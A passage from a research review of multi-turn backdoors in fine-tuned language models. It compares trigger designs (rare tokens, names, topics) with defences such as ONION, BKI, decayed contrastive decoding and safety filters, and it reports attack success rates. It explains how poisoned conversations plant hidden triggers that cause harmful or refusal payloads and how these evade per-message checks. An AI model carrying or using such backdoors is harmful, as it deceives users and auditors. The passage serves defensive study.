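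Because the number of poisoned conversations needed is nearly constant, a larger training set gives little protection by diluting them. This does not establish how many a two-topic trigger requires. It may need more than a fixed phrase does, because the model also has to learn when not to activate the backdoor. Hao and colleagues did not try fewer than 2,000.

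## Why defences that read one message at a time can miss it

Hao, Yang and Lin argue that spreading a trigger over several turns makes a backdoor "more stealthy and more difficult to defend against". Their argument assumes that each user message reads naturally, so a filter that looks for odd wording has nothing to remove. It also assumes that the model answers normally when either trigger topic comes up alone, so an auditor who asks single questions gets the replies a safe model would give. If both assumptions hold, a check that never combines turns will find nothing wrong.

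A filter that reads messages separately cannot recognise the trigger, because every message in a triggered conversation could also appear in an ordinary one, and the filter has to treat it the same way in both. An auditor can test combinations of turns, but the number of tests grows quickly. With a list of 100 candidate topics, testing each topic alone takes 100 tests, every ordered pair takes 9,900, and every ordered set of three takes 970,200. Software can run 9,900 short conversations without much trouble, so a two-topic trigger is only moderately well hidden if both topics are on the list.

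Hao and colleagues have fairly good evidence for the second premise, since their backdoored models still refused most questions on a single harmful topic. The evidence for the first is thinner, just the two similarity scores, one of them true by definition. The scores measure how far an added bank question shifts the meaning of a harmful one, which is not quite the same as whether the text looks odd. The only defence they tested was re-alignment. They ran no detector, so they did not test the conclusion directly.

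*CleanGen* (2024) later tested a defence on single-turn and multi-turn backdoored models that Hao and colleagues supplied. The defence works on the model's answer as the model writes it, so the test does not show whether a defence that reads the user's messages one at a time would miss the trigger.

### Words and names spread over two turns

Tong and colleagues ran the closest test of that question. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on sets of conversations. In 5%, 10% or 20% of the conversations, each of the first two user messages contained one part of a trigger. They tried three kinds of trigger: the rare tokens "bb" and "cf", the names John and Jeff placed before a message like speaker labels in a script, and strings optimised by a search algorithm. The backdoor made the model reply with a fixed sentence declining to answer, however innocent the question.

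They tested two existing defences. The first, ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, removes words that make a text improbable. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For words w₁ to wₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ log Pr(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)).

As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes it, ONION uses a language model to compute the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, and of the text with the i-th word deleted, pᵢ. It then gives that word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. Deleting a stray "cf" makes the rest much easier to predict, so "cf" gets a high score. The language model can be small. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

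The second defence, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI; Chen and Dai, 2021), looks for single words that have a large effect on the model, measured by how much each word changes the activity in the last hidden layer.

Developers normally use ONION and BKI to clean training data. Tong and colleagues found that this took about six times as long as fine-tuning, because each method has to run a model once for every word, so they applied both methods only to the test conversations. The table gives the ASR for each trigger, with ranges covering the three poisoning rates. The last column gives results for Tong and colleagues' own defence.

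| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare words | 96–99% | 1–2% | 96–99% | 10–30% |
| Mistral-7B, names | 85–98% | 50–55% | 90–99% | 12–32% |
| Mistral-7B, optimised strings | 79–100% | 0–12% | 79–100% | 0–3% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare words | 75–100% | 7–71% | 75–99% | 11–17% |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 63–90% | 46–55% | 63–85% | 3–7% |
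| Llama-3-8B, optimised strings | 65–85% | 27–31% | 64–85% | 11–19% |

ONION disabled the backdoor on Mistral when the triggers were rare words, even though it scores words without checking whether two messages belong together. This complicates the argument about single messages. A distributed trigger needs all of its parts, so a filter only has to delete one of them. For the same reason, ONION must have missed most of the names. At 5% poisoning it lowered their ASR on Mistral from 97.6% to 54.6%, and if it caught each name independently, catching about a quarter of them would explain the whole drop.

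The names' ordinary appearance protected them from ONION, and spreading them over two turns added no protection. Topics should be even harder for ONION to catch, because a plain question about cash machines contains no inserted word to delete, but Tong and colleagues did not test topics.

BKI failed almost completely. Tong and colleagues argue that this is because no single word in a distributed trigger has much effect on the model, and only the combination does. This is right if BKI scores the words of each message in isolation. Adding "cf" to a message on its own changes little, because the model has learned to ignore a partial trigger. But when "bb" is already in the conversation, deleting "cf" has a large effect, turning a refusal into a normal answer. A version of BKI that deleted words from the full history and compared the model's final answers should detect this. The failure is therefore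 evidence against scoring words message by message, and less clearly against looking for influential words.

### Partial triggers and reversed order

Tong and colleagues also tested the second premise, that a partial trigger does nothing. It mostly held on Mistral, where one part alone set off the backdoor in 0% to 11% of conversations, but on Llama-3-8B the figure ranged from 0.4% to 60%. The Llama model with 5% rare-word poisoning even gave the planted refusal in about 36% of conversations with no trigger at all. Users would soon notice that, so contrast data does not guarantee a well-hidden backdoor. The untriggered refusals also help explain why ONION seemed so weak on this model, lowering the ASR only from 75% to 71%, since many of the remaining refusals would have appeared anyway.

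The paper also tests rearranged triggers on Mistral. Swapping the two parts made little difference for names and optimised strings, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 70% to nearly 100% across all three trigger types. Leaving the first part in the first message and moving the second to the third message had a larger effect. The ASR was then 51% to 68% for names and rare words, and 12% to 76% for optimised strings. The paper describes the backdoor as invariant to position, which fits the results for swapped parts better than those for parts placed further apart.

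In a third test, the first part of the trigger appeared twice and the second was left out. When the parts were names, this almost never activated the backdoor (under 0.3% of the time), so the model had learned to respond to the specific pair of names. It activated the backdoor 19% to 74% of the time with rare words, and 6% to 76% with optimised strings. Those models had partly learned to react to any two odd strings, which makes the backdoor easier to find by accident.

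### Decayed contrastive decoding

Tong and colleagues' own defence does not inspect the user's messages. It changes how the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one can read a provisional prediction from an intermediate layer as if the model stopped there. They suspected that a backdoor shows up as an abrupt change of prediction near the end of the stack. For each token, the method works as follows:

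1. Read a provisional prediction from each of the last eight candidate layers.
2. Pick the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is below E(t) times the highest probability at the chosen layer. Here t is the position in the answer, and E(t) shrinks exponentially as the answer goes on.
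4. Score each remaining token x by log[q_final(x) / (q_mid(x) · E(t))], where q_final and q_mid are its probabilities at the final and chosen layers, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The backdoor gives a high final probability to tokens that only the last layers favour. The method is meant to steer the model away from these tokens at the start of the answer. After a few normal words, the model tends to continue normally, because its earlier words influence the later ones. The correction is meant to decay at that point to protect the quality of the rest of the answer.

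The printed formula does not match this description well. Dividing by q_mid raises the score of tokens that the late layers favour, which is the opposite of what the explanation describes. E(t) is the same for every token, so it cancels in step 4 and matters only in step 3. The measured results depend on the code, which may differ from the formula.

This defence cut the attack success rate to between 0.35% and 31.5%, and it was the only one of the three to work well against names. It adds little computation because it uses intermediate layers that the model computes anyway. ONION was still better against rare words on Mistral.

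The defence makes answers somewhat worse on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions for chat models. Tong and colleagues call the decline slight. But their figure, a gap of less than one point out of ten, compares the defended Llama model with Mistral, so it doesn't measure how much quality Llama lost.

They did not test the method on topic triggers or harmful answers, and it may not work on them. Their payload was always the same sentence, so the method could stop it by disturbing the first few words, but a harmful answer can begin in many ways. They also note that safety fine-tuning most strongly affects the first words of an answer. A method that alters those words might weaken genuine refusals, and they did not measure how the defended models respond to harmful questions.

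### An ordinary safety filter could catch the harmful answer

The attack that Hao and colleagues built has a more basic weakness. Although the trigger is hidden, the last question openly asks how to commit a crime and the answer explains how. A safety filter, meaning a classifier that flags harmful questions and answers, could stop the exchange without detecting the backdoor or combining turns, because the final message is harmful by itself. Some defences that read one message at a time should therefore work quite well.

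The experiments support this objection. GPT-4 had classified the last answer as unsafe in every successful attack, so using it as an output filter with the same instructions would have blocked essentially all of them, except any it classified differently the second time.

A filter could also remove the poisoned conversations before training, which would help a company that collects data from outsiders. Someone using a finished model never sees the training data, and would have to filter the model's inputs or outputs.

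Yang and colleagues recommend much the same thing. They advise developers to filter harmful material out of training data, re-align models on a wide range of harmful scenarios, and monitor inputs in real time so that a deployed model does not respond to malicious queries. The first and third measures are safety filtering. To support the second, they cite their experiment with larger re-alignment sets, but that experiment varied the amount of data, not the range of scenarios it covered.

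The objection has limits, because someone who runs a small open model may have no filter and rely on the model to refuse. Filters also make mistakes, and they can only recognise payloads that look harmful. As an example of the last problem, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, planted a backdoor whose payload was a polite refusal. They measured how well existing classifiers separated triggered prompts from clean ones using auROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

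In their test with two trigger words, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B and OpenAI's moderation service scored between 0.49 and 0.50. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 0.18 to 0.45, so it tended to rate the triggered exchanges as safer than the clean ones. That is reasonable for a safety classifier, since a polite refusal is not dangerous. But the filter that defeats a robbery backdoor would therefore miss one that makes a model useless or plants advertising.

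### Newer defences, tested within one prompt

Lin and colleagues' own detector looks for the trigger's effect on the model. It hides small random sets of words in the prompt and measures how much hiding each set changes the model's predictions for the answer the model has already begun. It flags the prompt if hiding one set has a far larger effect than hiding the others. Its auROC in the two-word test was between 0.98 and 1.00.

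Lin and colleagues call these triggers distributed, but both words were in a single prompt and either one was enough to set off the backdoor. A trigger that needs both parts might be easier for this method to stop, because hiding either part would be enough, provided the detector covers the whole conversation. A topic used as a trigger is harder to hide. By default, the method hides about five words at a time in a 200-word conversation, so the subject of banking would still be clear from both the user's question and the model's reply.

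The same test casts some doubt on ONION's good results with rare words. When Lin and colleagues used ONION's scores to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, the auROC was only 0.57 to 0.68. Clean text evidently contains many words that ONION scores as suspicious. ONION may therefore have disabled the rare-word backdoors partly by deleting harmless words too, but Tong and colleagues do not report such deletions.

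*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of payload, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Different backdoors that produce harmful answers cause similar changes in the model's later layers, so removing the known one tends to remove the unknown one too.

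They tested this on a trigger made of "2024" and a random string of letters. Removing the dummy backdoor cut the ASR from 32–66% to 0–1% on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both parts were again in one prompt. In this test, the defender also planted the dummy backdoor during the original training, which a downstream user cannot do.

Iwahana and colleagues did test their method on finished models, with other triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style from 93% to 7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left it at 88%. Like a topic, a style runs through a whole message, so this result is mildly encouraging for defending against topic triggers.

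However, the defender has to guess the payload. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful questions. The right guess is obvious for the robbery backdoor, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who design a backdoor to resist the method.

Even a filter that reads all the user's messages together can miss a trigger that lies outside them, such as the turn number in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* or the model's earlier reply in *The Model Plants the Trigger*.
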